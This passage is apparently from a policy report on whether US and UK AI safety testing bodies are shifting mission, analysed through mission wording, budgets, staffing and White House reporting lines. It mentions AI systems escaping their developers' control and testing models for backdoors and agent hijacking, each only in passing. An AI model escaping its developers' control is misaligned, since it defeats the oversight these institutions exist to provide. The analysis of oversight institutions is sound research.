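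The mission sentence has changed too. On its *About us* page, the AI Safety Institute described its mission as minimizing surprise "to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute described its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and said it also develops and tests mitigations. Governments have replaced humanity as the stated beneficiary, which could matter if the institute also published less. But the new mission sentence doesn't limit the risks to security, so it is broader than Kyle's account of the institute in 2025.

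### What the US Commerce Department kept, added and dropped

The American baseline is the strategic vision of May 2024. Its three goals, as listed in NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, all contain the phrase "AI safety". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the document that announced the center's new name on June 3, 2025, "safety" occurs only as part of the old name. The statement lists six tasks, which compare with the 2024 goals as follows:

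| Status | Function | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Guidelines and best practices, now for the "security" of AI systems, and help with voluntary standards | G |
| Kept | Voluntary agreements with developers, and unclassified evaluations of risks to national security | E |
| Kept | Coordination with other federal agencies on evaluation | X |
| Added | Assessments of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and international competition | E, possibly P |
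| Added | Evaluations of adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence | E |
| Added | Opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation, and US "dominance" of international standards | P |
| Dropped | Advancing the science of AI safety, as a stated goal | R |
| Dropped | Supporting institutions and communities around AI safety | X |

The removal of "safety" from the institute's name is limited evidence of a change in mission, because the institute's national security work and the language of national leadership both predate Lutnick. The earlier institute did a good deal of national security work, and in November 2024 it set up a taskforce for it with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. In its announcement, the Biden administration also spoke of maintaining American leadership in AI. NIST reported that the taskforce continued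 after the renaming and had participants from more than 10 agencies by May 2026.

The two dropped functions also need to be checked against what the center does. "Collaborative research" still appears in the statement's introduction, although its subject is now "harnessing and securing" commercial AI. NIST's news page lists joint work by the center and the British institute under both bodies' newer names, so some international cooperation continued after it was removed from the list. The same page describes a consortium focused on AI innovation and adoption.

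A smaller edit, to the adjective describing risks, may matter more. The 2024 vision included plans to test models for "potential and emerging" risks, while under the 2025 statement the center is to focus on "demonstrable" ones, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. By most accounts, a model that evades human control is a potential risk. A director could cite the new adjective to stop testing for it, or continue testing by arguing that recent incidents had demonstrated the risk. This kind of ambiguity makes later conversion possible, and a word count would not detect it because the adjective occurs only once.

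Commentators disagreed about the center's direction. Carvao (2025) saw the emphasis moving from safety to "secure innovation" and called Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory. Lutnick had said national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation and innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", then promised that AI systems would remain secure to national security standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the center's focus on model evaluation and security vulnerabilities. Its president, Brad Carson, said the remaining challenge was to give the center enough resources and authority. Nextgov reported that the center would pay more attention to the potential of commercial systems.

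The American wording is stronger evidence of a new purpose than the British wording. Protecting American companies from foreign rules falls outside every function in the 2024 vision, and no change in AI risks would explain why a testing body should do it. But Lutnick announced the task openly and kept testing duties alongside it, so the wording alone is evidence of layering, not conversion.

### A false positive: "super intelligence"

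The center's third name shows how badly wording can mislead. Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* that President Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since at least July 2025. In a speech to the United Nations on September 22, 2026, he said US documents would use "super" instead of "artificial". An executive order followed a week later.

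The order covers every executive department and agency. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, but the order uses the term as a new name for the same systems as before.

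The center's mission page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, has the same introduction and six tasks as the 2025 statement, with "SI" in place of "AI" nine times. The only other edits to the tasks replace references to particular NIST units with "NIST staff". Each version is about 240 words long. "AI" as a separate word fell from nine uses to none, and with 0.5 added to each count, the log-odds ratio is about 3.0. That is more than twice the figure in the "safety" example, and its 95 percent range, 0.1 to 5.8, excludes zero. A researcher who relied on word rates would report a large and statistically significant change even though the center's listed duties had stayed the same.

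Comparing the center with other agencies corrects most of the error:

adjusted change = log-odds ratio at the center − log-odds ratio at comparison agencies

If offices with no role in AI safety also show a value near 3.0, subtracting it leaves almost nothing to explain. In practice the subtraction will be imprecise because agencies have complied unevenly. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, introduces it as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. An agency that updates its website quickly would appear to have changed more than one that updates slowly, regardless of their missions.

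Some see the switch as more than a change of label. In Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jason Blazakis argues that Trump has entered a dispute over whether AI will lead to utopia or catastrophe. Hendrix connects the new term with the administration's aim of technological dominance. Both may be right about the president's attitude, but that is separate from the center's mission.

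The name change went beyond the order. Replacing the term alone would have produced a "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", but the new name puts innovation ahead of standards and adds the word "Advancing". Someone may have wanted to signal a priority, or only to keep the acronym close to the old one. This is very weak evidence of mission conversion, since the six tasks stayed the same and in the same order. The center still writes testing guidance under the new name, including a draft on measuring "SI-driven uplift" that is open for public comment until February 2027.

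### A large study of wording on environmental websites

Word counts work much better across thousands of pages. Nost and colleagues belong to the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, which began monitoring US federal websites around the time of Trump's first election. Its experts chose a first set of pages on environment, climate and energy, and invited the public to suggest others. Software then followed links from these pages. By 2018 the group had a database of about 40,000 web addresses from 13 agencies, most from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Energy Department, NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

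The researchers compared only pages with archived copies from both 2016 and 2020. This "paired-page" design prevents a common error. If an agency adds a thousand pages on an unrelated subject, the term "climate change" becomes less frequent across its whole site even though nobody has edited a word about the climate. The design leaves out any page missing a usable copy from one of the two years, so the researchers tracked removed links separately.

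By one estimate, use of the term "climate change" fell by 38 percent between 2016 and 2020, and the public lost access to as much as 20 percent of the EPA's website. Changes were more common at Cabinet agencies and on highly visible pages, a pattern that random maintenance would be unlikely to produce.

An earlier report from the same group covered 5,301 pages, on which mentions of "climate change" fell from 6,552 in 2016 to 4,912 in 2018, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EDGI Releases Report On Censorship Of Climate Info On Federal Websites* (2019). If the total amount of text stayed about the same, the log-odds ratio is 0.29, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.25 to 0.33. This is much smaller than the 3.0 from the center's mission page, but far more certain because it is based on so many mentions. Nost and Gehrke also found that use of "climate change", "clean energy"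 and "adaptation" together fell by 26 percent, while use of vaguer terms such as "resilience" and "energy independence" rose by 26 percent. Of the 136 pages that lost "climate change" entirely, 73 belonged to the EPA.

The group expected hostile changes and chose pages where it thought they might occur, so the percentages do not describe federal websites in general. In a separate check of part of the work, *Retrogressive document manipulation of US federal environmental websites* (Frew, Nelson and Weigle, 2024) matched the group's data with search queries and found that in 2020 the pages contained fewer of the terms people search for than they had in 2016. This supports the group's finding that the information became harder to find, but it does not test the choice of pages.

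The study also describes a false alarm. In 2017 the National Park Service took down the climate action plans of 92 parks, which worried scientists and campaigners, but it later restored them after updating the files to meet accessibility rules. Nost and colleagues also found that political appointees do not always order deliberate edits, and that staff sometimes censor themselves. New wording can therefore reflect what employees think their superiors want before anyone has given them different work.

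### How much weight wording can bear

The environmental study measured wording and access to information, but did not test whether agencies that changed their language also changed what they did. In one suggestive case, the EPA took down its website on the Clean Power Plan, a climate regulation, more than two years before it officially repealed the rule, and redirected visitors to a page on "energy independence". The change in wording was an early warning in that case, but the study did not count wording changes that were followed by no change in policy, so it does not show how reliable such warnings are.

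Without that count, any estimate of how strongly wording indicates conversion is a judgment. It can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if conversion has occurred than if it has not. For a government-wide change of vocabulary, the ratio should be close to 1, which means it is no evidence either way. A new name for a single body might have a ratio between 1 and 2, since new governments often rename things they intend to keep. Adding or excluding a named function is more informative, with a ratio of perhaps 2 to 4, because an official has committed the body to doing something different.

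Unchanged wording is weak evidence that a body's mission is unchanged, as the history of the Sherman Act shows. A government that wanted to redirect a testing body quietly would have good reason to leave its mission page as it was, so comparing official wording is most likely to miss the cases that best fit the definition of mission conversion.

A change in listed functions can count as one of the two kinds of evidence the rule requires, but a new name or a shift in word rates should not count on its own. Researchers can also check a change in listed functions against the other records. If the British exclusion affected the institute's work, the institute should have published little or nothing on bias since February 2025 and more on crime. If the American addition had a similar effect, some of the center's staff should be working on foreign regulation, and its budget or job advertisements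 may show how many.

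## Budget lines

Budgets seem to be firmer evidence than the wording of a mission page, because a government can rewrite the page quickly but has to pay for a body's work and account to a legislature for the money. However, published figures rarely show how a small testing body spends its money, and some don't show the body at all.

### Request, appropriation and spending

In the United States, the administration first sends Congress a budget request. Congress then passes an appropriation, the law that makes money available. The agency commits this money to salaries, contracts and grants, and budget tables record those commitments as "obligations". An authorization, such as the $20 million a year in the bill to codify the US center, provides no money by itself.

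These figures can differ widely. For fiscal 2026, NIST (2025) requested $831.9 million for the whole agency, a cut of about $628 million. Congress rejected the cut and provided $1.847 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. President Trump signed the bill on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). In mid-June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) still listed the agency's 2026 spending plan as under review in the executive branch.

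The center's share appears in the joint explanatory statement, which congressional negotiators publish alongside the bill. Federal Budget IQ, which follows appropriations, quotes the statement as providing "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work and "up to" $10 million for work through the center. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could spend less on the center and still follow the text. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress asking for more money left out "up to" and described the $10 million as allocated to the center.

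Actual spending can move differently from either figure. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows that the agency received $51.0 million for AI in 2025 but obligated only $38.2 million. It carried money over and expected to obligate $70.0 million in 2026, against an appropriation of $56.0 million. Obligations would rise by 83 percent while the appropriation rose by 10 percent. Comparing one year's appropriation with the next year's obligations would therefore show a false trend.

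An administration can also hold money back. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that lawmakers questioned the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1 billion in delayed grants at the National Science Foundation. An official who wanted to weaken one of the center's functions could similarly delay its funding without asking Congress for a cut.

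Money can also come from other agencies. For 2025, the financing table for NIST's main research account lists $1.5 million from the Justice Department for law enforcement standards and $4.3 million from the General Services Administration for IT modernization. The table does not divide the money by office, so payments to the center from a security agency could be hard to trace even if they mattered a great deal to its mission.

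### Where the British money appears

British departments ask Parliament for money in a Main Estimate and revise the request in a Supplementary Estimate later in the financial year, which starts in April. The "outturn" is what they spent. Day-to-day costs fall under the resource budget, while research and development counts as capital, so a research body's costs can fall under both.

The UK AI Security Institute's budget is hard to find in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*. The document puts AI under a heading that also covers broadband, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office. That heading held £108.4 million in resource spending and £238.3 million in capital. The institute's budget could double or halve with little visible effect on these totals.

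The annual report has more detail on the institute's activity than on its money. According to DSIT (2026), the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. The permanent secretary's statement gives a figure of up to £500 million for the department's Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, but no figure for the institute.

Answers to parliamentary questions can fill such gaps. In March 2026 a minister disclosed the Sovereign AI Unit's allocation in reply to a question about AI safety startups (Parallel Parliament, *New Businesses*, 2026). A question asking for the institute's actual spending by team and year would be more useful than anything in the estimates.

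### The mission share of spending

The most useful measure is the proportion of a body's money that goes to its original functions, which are codes E, R, G and X on the coding sheet:

mission share = spending on original functions ÷ total spending

Rent, administration and other shared costs should be divided among the functions in proportion to their direct costs. It is also necessary to know whether the original functions are losing purchasing power:

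real mission spending = spending on original functions ÷ (current price level ÷ price level in the first year)

Suppose a testing body starts with $10 million, of which $8 million pays for its original functions, and prices rise by 10 percent over four years. The table shows two hypothetical scenarios.

| | First year | Later, with a flat total | Later, with a doubled total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
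| Spending on original functions | $8 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| Mission share | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Real mission spending | $8.0 million | $3.6 million | $7.3 million |

If the total budget stays flat while the original mission's share halves, real spending on the mission falls by 55 percent, but the total doesn't show it. If the total doubles while the share halves, the mission's funding loses value only through inflation, and ministers could truthfully call the budget a record investment. Both cases are evidence that the body's purpose is moving, but they call for different judgments about harm.

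### The US center's budget

The center has been very small throughout. ABC News put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The figure is a round one for the period, and NIST's budget tables combine the center with the agency's other AI work. The 2027 budget request is the first large change.

| Fiscal year | US center | All NIST AI work | NIST laboratory programs | NIST total without earmarks |
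|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | No separate line | $51.0 million | $857.2 million | $1,157.0 million |
| 2026, enacted | Up to $10 million | $56.0 million | $843.9 million | $1,183.9 million |
| 2027, requested | $27 million | $73.0 million | $729.2 million | $854.0 million |

NIST gives the center's existing base as $11 million, not $10 million, and requests another $16 million. Gates and Szakal describe an increase from $11 million to $28 million. The extra million is probably an adjustment for inflation, because Gates and Szakal compare the request with the 2026 appropriation, while NIST compares it with a 2027 base that already includes $947,000 for rising costs. A million dollars is nearly a tenth of the center's existing budget, so a researcher should take every year's figure from one source where possible.

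Comparisons with the parent agency's budget need similar care. NIST's total rose by 60 percent between 2025 and 2026, from $1,157.0 million to $1,847.1 million, but $663.2 million of the 2026 total was earmarked for projects that members of Congress had chosen individually. Funding for NIST's own laboratories fell by 1.6 percent. A flat budget for the center would look like deliberate neglect beside NIST's total, but the center did about as well as the laboratories.

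The 2027 request would increase the center's budget by 145 percent. But it would cut the Commerce Department's budget by 12.4 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. NIST's laboratory programs would lose 14 percent, with cuts of about a third in quantum science and biotechnology. AI is the only program for which NIST requested an increase. The center's budget would equal 3.7 percent of the laboratory programs' budget, up from 1.3 percent.

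If Congress agrees to the increase, hostility cannot explain the center's small budget in 2027. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Kratsios has told lawmakers the center would benefit from more resources. The House plan for 2027 would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration wants, so under that plan too, an increase for the center would have to come out of a shrinking laboratory budget.

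The earlier flat budget fits drift better than conversion, because the center's money stayed about the same while AI models became far more capable.

### The UK institute's budget

ABC News's comparison implies that the British institute has roughly $80 million a year, or about £60 million at the exchange rate Hürriyet Daily News used in October 2026. This estimate can't show whether the institute's budget has grown since 2023.

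The latest settlement is the additional £120 million the government announced that month. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the number of years it covers. The money would triple a £60 million annual budget if spent in one year, but would increase it by half, or £30 million a year, if spread evenly over four. A comparison with the American request requires knowing the period, because the $27 million for the US center is a one-year figure.

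Comparing the institute's funding with that of its parent department, DSIT, is also difficult. DSIT's capital budget for 2025–26 was 10 percent above its actual capital spending the previous year, but about £1 billion of the £1.3 billion increase came from the timing of invoices for European Union programs. An institute whose funding rose by only 3 percent that year would not have been singled out for restraint.

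The resource budget is even easier to misread. DSIT sought £1,177.5 million for 2025–26. For 2026–27 it sought £917.8 million, according to Beyond the Vote's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology Main Estimates Memoranda 2026-27* (2026), a summary of the department's memorandum. The summary describes this as a 35.9 percent increase, although the second figure is 22 percent lower than the first. The figures are consistent if the 2026–27 total excludes depreciation, the accounting charge for aging assets, which made up £502.1 million of the 2025–26 total.

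The series then breaks because the new Burnham government decided in July 2026 to disband DSIT and move its work into a larger department. A member of the House of Lords asked for assurances that the institute would keep its momentum, according to Computer Weekly, which reported both developments. From then on, the institute's budget needs a new comparison group, preferably other research teams that moved with it.

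### Why the signal often fails

Rocco and Thurston warn that gradual change seldom shows up directly in budgets, and this applies especially to bodies this small. Even where a budget line exists, officials may change the figure for administrative reasons. DSIT's capital budget for "capability", which covers corporate and running costs, fell by 82.5 percent during 2025–26 because the department had not finished allocating money internally when it set the original figure. If the institute's line fell by a similar amount for the same reason, the fall would look like an attack on its mission.

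Budget tables also tend to classify money by what it buys, so a scientist's salary appears under the same heading whether the scientist tests a model for dangerous capabilities or prepares a comparison to help sell it. For example, of the $16 million increase NIST requested for the center, about $5.1 million would go to pay and benefits, and most of the rest to contracts, equipment, communications and other services.

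Other resources never appear in the budget. Companies can give a testing body free access to their models, and another agency can lend it staff while still paying them. The plan to move three of the US center's officials to the White House would leave NIST's budget unchanged if NIST kept paying their salaries. Donations can be larger than the public money. HM Treasury expects the planned AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate British body, to receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a testing body came to depend on such gifts from the companies it tests, its independence could weaken while its budget stayed the same.

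A change in a body's total budget is weak evidence of mission conversion, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. A government might well give the US center more money if it had converted the center to promotion, or if it had become more worried about dangerous models.

### Money with a stated purpose

Budget documents are much stronger evidence of mission conversion when they tie a sum to a function outside the original mission. NIST's 2027 request comes close to this, justifying the center's increase as a way to accelerate AI innovation, "global adoption of American AI" and American "marketplace dominance". These promotional aims go further than the 2024 strategic vision did.

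Under the detailed plan, NIST would spend $11 million on rapid testing of American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats, which is evaluation. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". That could mean testing models for political censorship or advertising the American ones, so this money should get both codes. Of the 34 new positions, 29 are technical, including five AI evaluation scientists and two senior cyber offense specialists. The performance target for 2027 is eight published testing and evaluation reports if Congress grants the increase and four if it does not.

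These amounts put the mission share of the $27 million anywhere from 41 percent, if only the rapid testing counts as original work, to 100 percent, if the existing $11 million base and the mixed $5 million also count. The base is the largest unknown. In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center, including support for AI adoption across the US economy and an international environment favorable to American AI, but did not say how much money each would receive.

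The request is modest evidence of conversion, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.5 to 2, because some of this language would probably appear even without conversion. Agencies write requests to please the administration that approves them, and NIST as a whole has a mission to promote American industrial competitiveness. The British wording is evidence against conversion. HM Treasury ties the £120 million to testing, research and technical standards, which all fit the founding paper, and puts another £60 million for British AI companies into the separate Sovereign AI Fund.

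Text that Congress adopts deserves more weight than a request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* links AI research to "American competitiveness", but the same sentence covers weather and climate research, so it is weak evidence about the center. A final statement that set aside money for the center to promote American AI abroad would be stronger evidence, with a ratio of perhaps 3 to 5. It would be stronger still if it also reduced the money for testing.

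Decisions to move money during the year could be just as revealing. In its *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, which covers a different bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee treats any item with a dollar amount in the law or its accompanying reports as a distinct program and expects agencies to justify moving funds between programs. If Congress gave the center's evaluation work its own dollar figure under a similar rule, officials would have to explain in writing any decision to spend that money on promotion.

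## Staff, leadership and reporting lines

A safety body's staff can change completely while its budget stays the same. Staffing and reporting lines provide four separate signals: how many people leave, which people leave, who replaces them, and whom the body reports to. News reports of a "gutted" agency tend to mix these together, but mass departures can weaken a body without changing its purpose, and a new reporting line can change its purpose even if nobody leaves.

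### Calculating a departure rate

The basic measure is simple:

departure rate = people who left during the year ÷ staff at the start of the year

NIST had roughly 3,400 staff in February 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*, Zhang (2026) found from federal personnel data that more than 700 people left that year. Together, these figures give a departure rate of about 21 percent. Zhang also found that NIST shrank by 17 percent, net of new hires. The net figure is less useful for detecting conversion, because an agency that replaced every departing scientist with a trade specialist would show no net change.

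The US center's rate means little without a comparison to the rest of the government. The whole federal civilian workforce shrank by about 10 percent over the same period, and the National Science Foundation by more than 30 percent. Inside NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory lost about 89 people and had 289 left in early 2026, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). If the laboratory hired nobody, it started with about 378 people and lost 24 percent of them. A rate of 20 to 25 percent at the center in 2025 would therefore have been normal for its part of the government.

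The center's actual rate is hard to obtain. Congress's audit office collected workforce data from the large federal departments and agencies for June 2025 to January 2026 (GAO, 2026), but data at that level don't isolate a small unit inside NIST. An outsider can compare dated copies of staff pages with public career profiles, but will miss people who appear in neither.

Small numbers also make staff turnover hard to interpret. If a center has 30 staff and each has a 21 percent chance of leaving in a year, the same as at NIST, about six departures would be typical. Nine or more would happen by chance about 15 percent of the time, and twelve or more about 1 percent. A researcher should probably not read much into fewer than twelve departures, and even that threshold assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues often leave together.

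Some departures are also scheduled, so expired terms should be recorded separately from resignations and dismissals. For example, NIST advertised a post on the center's Frontier Assessment team as an appointment that it can extend for up to four years without a new competition.

### Who leaves and who replaces them

Losing a fifth of the staff matters more if most of them were the people who could test a model. A second ratio captures this:

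specialist loss ratio = departure rate of specialists ÷ departure rate of other staff

A ratio above 1 means that experts are leaving at a higher rate than other staff. *Science* magazine made a similar comparison for people with doctorates in science and technical fields, in an analysis that the Genetic Literacy Project's *10,000 scientists gone* (2026) republished. On average, 14 agencies lost roughly three times as many of these experts in 2025 as in 2024. The National Science Foundation had a net loss of 205, or 40 percent. There and at three other agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency, these experts made up a disproportionate share of the losses. Because the pattern was so broad, a ratio somewhat above 1 at the center would be weak evidence of anything specific to the center.

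Job advertisements are the best public evidence about replacements because they show what managers wanted before anyone applied. The coder splits each advertisement into duties and assigns each duty to one of five backgrounds: model testing, security, standards, trade or communications. The results for four of the center's advertisements are as follows.

| Post | Main duties | Background code |
|---|---|---|
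| Frontier Assessment | Evaluate US and foreign models; track international competition and the spread of AI | Model testing, some trade |
| Cyber | Assess models' hacking abilities; brief national security officials | Security |
| Biology | Test biological AI models for national security purposes | Model testing and security |
| Agent Security | Test AI agents for weaknesses such as hijacking; develop guidelines | Model testing, security and standards |

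Required experience needs its own code because it can suggest a different mission from the job's duties. The Frontier Assessment post involves tracking competition, but NIST asks for experience in machine learning or software engineering, not trade. For the cyber post, NIST requires experience in offensive hacking and a current top-secret clearance, which excludes most academic researchers. The biology advertisement describes a scientific job with a security purpose, in which the employee would design and run evaluations. Briefing other officials should count as communications only if publicity is the main task.

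By late September 2026 the center had stopped recruiting, and NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed no vacancies on any of its six teams. Five teams mainly measure or test AI systems, and the sixth handles partnerships, guidelines and standards. One of the five also measures how far AI raises productivity, which is closer to adoption than to safety, but no team works mainly on trade or publicity. The teams' work is therefore modest evidence against conversion. The lack of vacancies is harder to interpret, because a federal hiring freeze has been in force since January 2025 and NIST asked its advisory committee in March 2026 how to recruit AI researchers faster.

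### Departures and directors at the US center

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in early February 2025, about a year after her appointment (Insurance Journal, 2025). Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and described the institute as "gutted". Fortune called the institute "effectively done for".

The cut that followed on March 3 was much smaller. NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees; 42 of them worked in the offices that fund semiconductor manufacturing, and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025). A researcher who coded the February reports as departures would have recorded a false positive. NIST eventually lost more people than forecast, but over a whole year and mostly in other ways. Only about 80 of the 700 took the government's paid resignation offer, and Zhang found no completed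 layoffs at NIST in the data.

The next director's tenure was extremely short, and accounts of it conflict. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a department official who told the Daily Signal that, while Burns was still going through the hiring process, the department had "decided to move in a different direction." *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (PYMNTS, 2026) relays a report by The Hill that the White House pushed Burns out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk cites a similar Washington Post account, in which officials asked Burns to resign once the White House realized where he had worked. The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

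By the department's account, the episode was a change of mind about a candidate. By the other account, the White House overruled the department and applied a loyalty test unrelated to competence. Even the second account would show only political control over the center, not a change in its purpose, because a government can insist on a friendly director for a body whose work it wants to continue.

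Chris Fall, who took the job instead, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science, held several posts at the Office of Naval Research and spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). On the coding sheet, a science manager with security experience replaces a model researcher, and neither man came from trade promotion.

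Fall resigned in July after three months, and the department gave no reason. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. The department's April statement, as Mitchell quoted it, called Fall "the next Director" and did not mention a short term. Arvind Raman, NIST's director since June 30, also became the center's acting director, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Sixteen weeks later, ABC News reported that the center still had no permanent leader.

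Leadership vacancies make mission conversion easier, but they are a poor indicator of it. An acting director who also runs a large parent agency has little time to defend the center's priorities. But the turnover doesn't seem to have disrupted the center's testing. Two people familiar with the center said in July that its tests and research were continuing as before, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, was still its head of AI safety.

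### Reporting to the White House

The center's formal reporting line has not changed. Its careers page, which NIST updated on September 30, 2026, describes it as a research unit that reports directly to the NIST director. The informal reporting line seems to have changed months earlier. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the center: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. That would put the invitation in or near the month when Burns left and Fall arrived.

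A letter from June fits this account. Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, neither of whom ran the Commerce Department or NIST, to ask about reports that the center had received orders to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The choice of addressees is weak evidence, but researchers can collect similar evidence without inside sources by recording who answers questions about a body, who signs its agreements and who speaks for it at hearings.

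Under the October plan, three senior officials from the center would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press about a request to report informally to a White House office.

ABC News reports that critics worry the White House could politicize decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Informal instructions make these risks worse, because nobody has to publish an instruction given over the phone, and a tester who objects to it has no formal decision to appeal.

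The other view is that proximity to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This view has some merit, because independence is of little use to a testing body that nobody listens to. By Transformer's account, the center was only marginally involved in the administration's decisions to restrict Anthropic's models in 2026, even though it seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities, but people closer to the president shaped the decision. Kratsios has also already said he favors more resources for the center.

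Both views could be correct, since the same reporting line can be used to pass warnings to superiors and to receive instructions from them. A researcher could judge which use dominates by comparing the center's findings on American models with the UK institute's findings on the same models. The critics' case would be much stronger if the center regularly found fewer problems than the institute after the change but had not done so before.

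The informal reporting line comes closest of all the staffing evidence to the textbook definition of conversion, because control over the people who apply the rules has moved while the rules have stayed the same. But a change in control doesn't establish a change in purpose. An administration might want this arrangement because it wanted to use the center for promotion, or because it had become alarmed by AI systems escaping their developers' control, as several did in the summer of 2026. A likelihood ratio of about 1.5 seems fair.

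### The UK institute's staff and leaders

Transformer put the British institute's workforce at more than three times the US center's. AISI's count of more than 100 technical staff does not give a departure rate, because an institute with 100 testers all year might have replaced five of them or fifty. The answer to a parliamentary question asking for leavers by team and length of service would provide that rate.

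The UK AI Security Institute's leadership has changed several times. Oliver Ilott, a founding director, became interim director general for AI at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in August 2025. *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* lists both "AI opportunities" and the institute among his responsibilities. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, then became the institute's interim director. His appointment appeared to cement a focus on national security, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw it as a step "away from safety".

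Within a year Beaumont was returning to GCHQ. UKTN (2026) reported in August that his successor was Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped to set up the institute. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. He had been head of safety at the taskforce that preceded the institute and later deputy director of its research unit, according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Anyone who took Beaumont's arrival as the start of a trend would have had to reverse that judgment ten months later. Interim appointments depend more on who is available than on a body's direction, so they are weak evidence of a change in mission.

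The new leadership is mild evidence of continuity. People who were present at the founding can still redirect an institute, but they are less likely to do so by accident, and staff can hold them to what they said in 2023.

British reporting lines are also evidence against treating closeness to the head of government as a sure sign of capture. While Jade Leung was the institute's chief technology officer, she also served as an AI adviser reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. The adviser role included positioning the UK to gain from AI. The whole institute has since moved to the center of government, into the Cabinet Office, according to its page on the government website. Its minister, Kanishka Narayan, serves both there and in the new combined department for business, science and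 trade, as the address on the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) shows, so one minister oversees both testing and industrial policy. Unlike Washington, the British government announced these arrangements, so Parliament can question them.

### Why officials leave when political direction changes

In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021) used personnel records covering millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011 to study departures before and after presidential elections. Senior career officials left at higher rates after elections, especially at the start of a presidential term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the president's. There were also signs that officials one level down stayed longer, apparently hoping for promotion into the vacancies.

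Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) found a different pattern in the workforce as a whole. For *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, they matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify each employee's party. Political appointees changed with administrations, but the civil service showed no such cycle, and most officials who disagreed with a president stayed. Their work may have suffered, however. Contracts overseen by procurement officers from the other party had cost overruns about 8 percent higher than those overseen by officers from the president's own party.

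The two findings are compatible if political exits are concentrated near the top. This makes Kelly's departure from the US center almost useless as evidence, because it came within weeks of a change of president. The departure of several senior evaluators in the middle of a presidential term would be more informative. A stable headcount is only partly reassuring, since people who dislike a new direction may stay and do less. Both studies mostly cover established agencies where staff have long careers, so the findings may not apply to a three-year-old center full of people on fixed terms.

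### The Agriculture Department's research service

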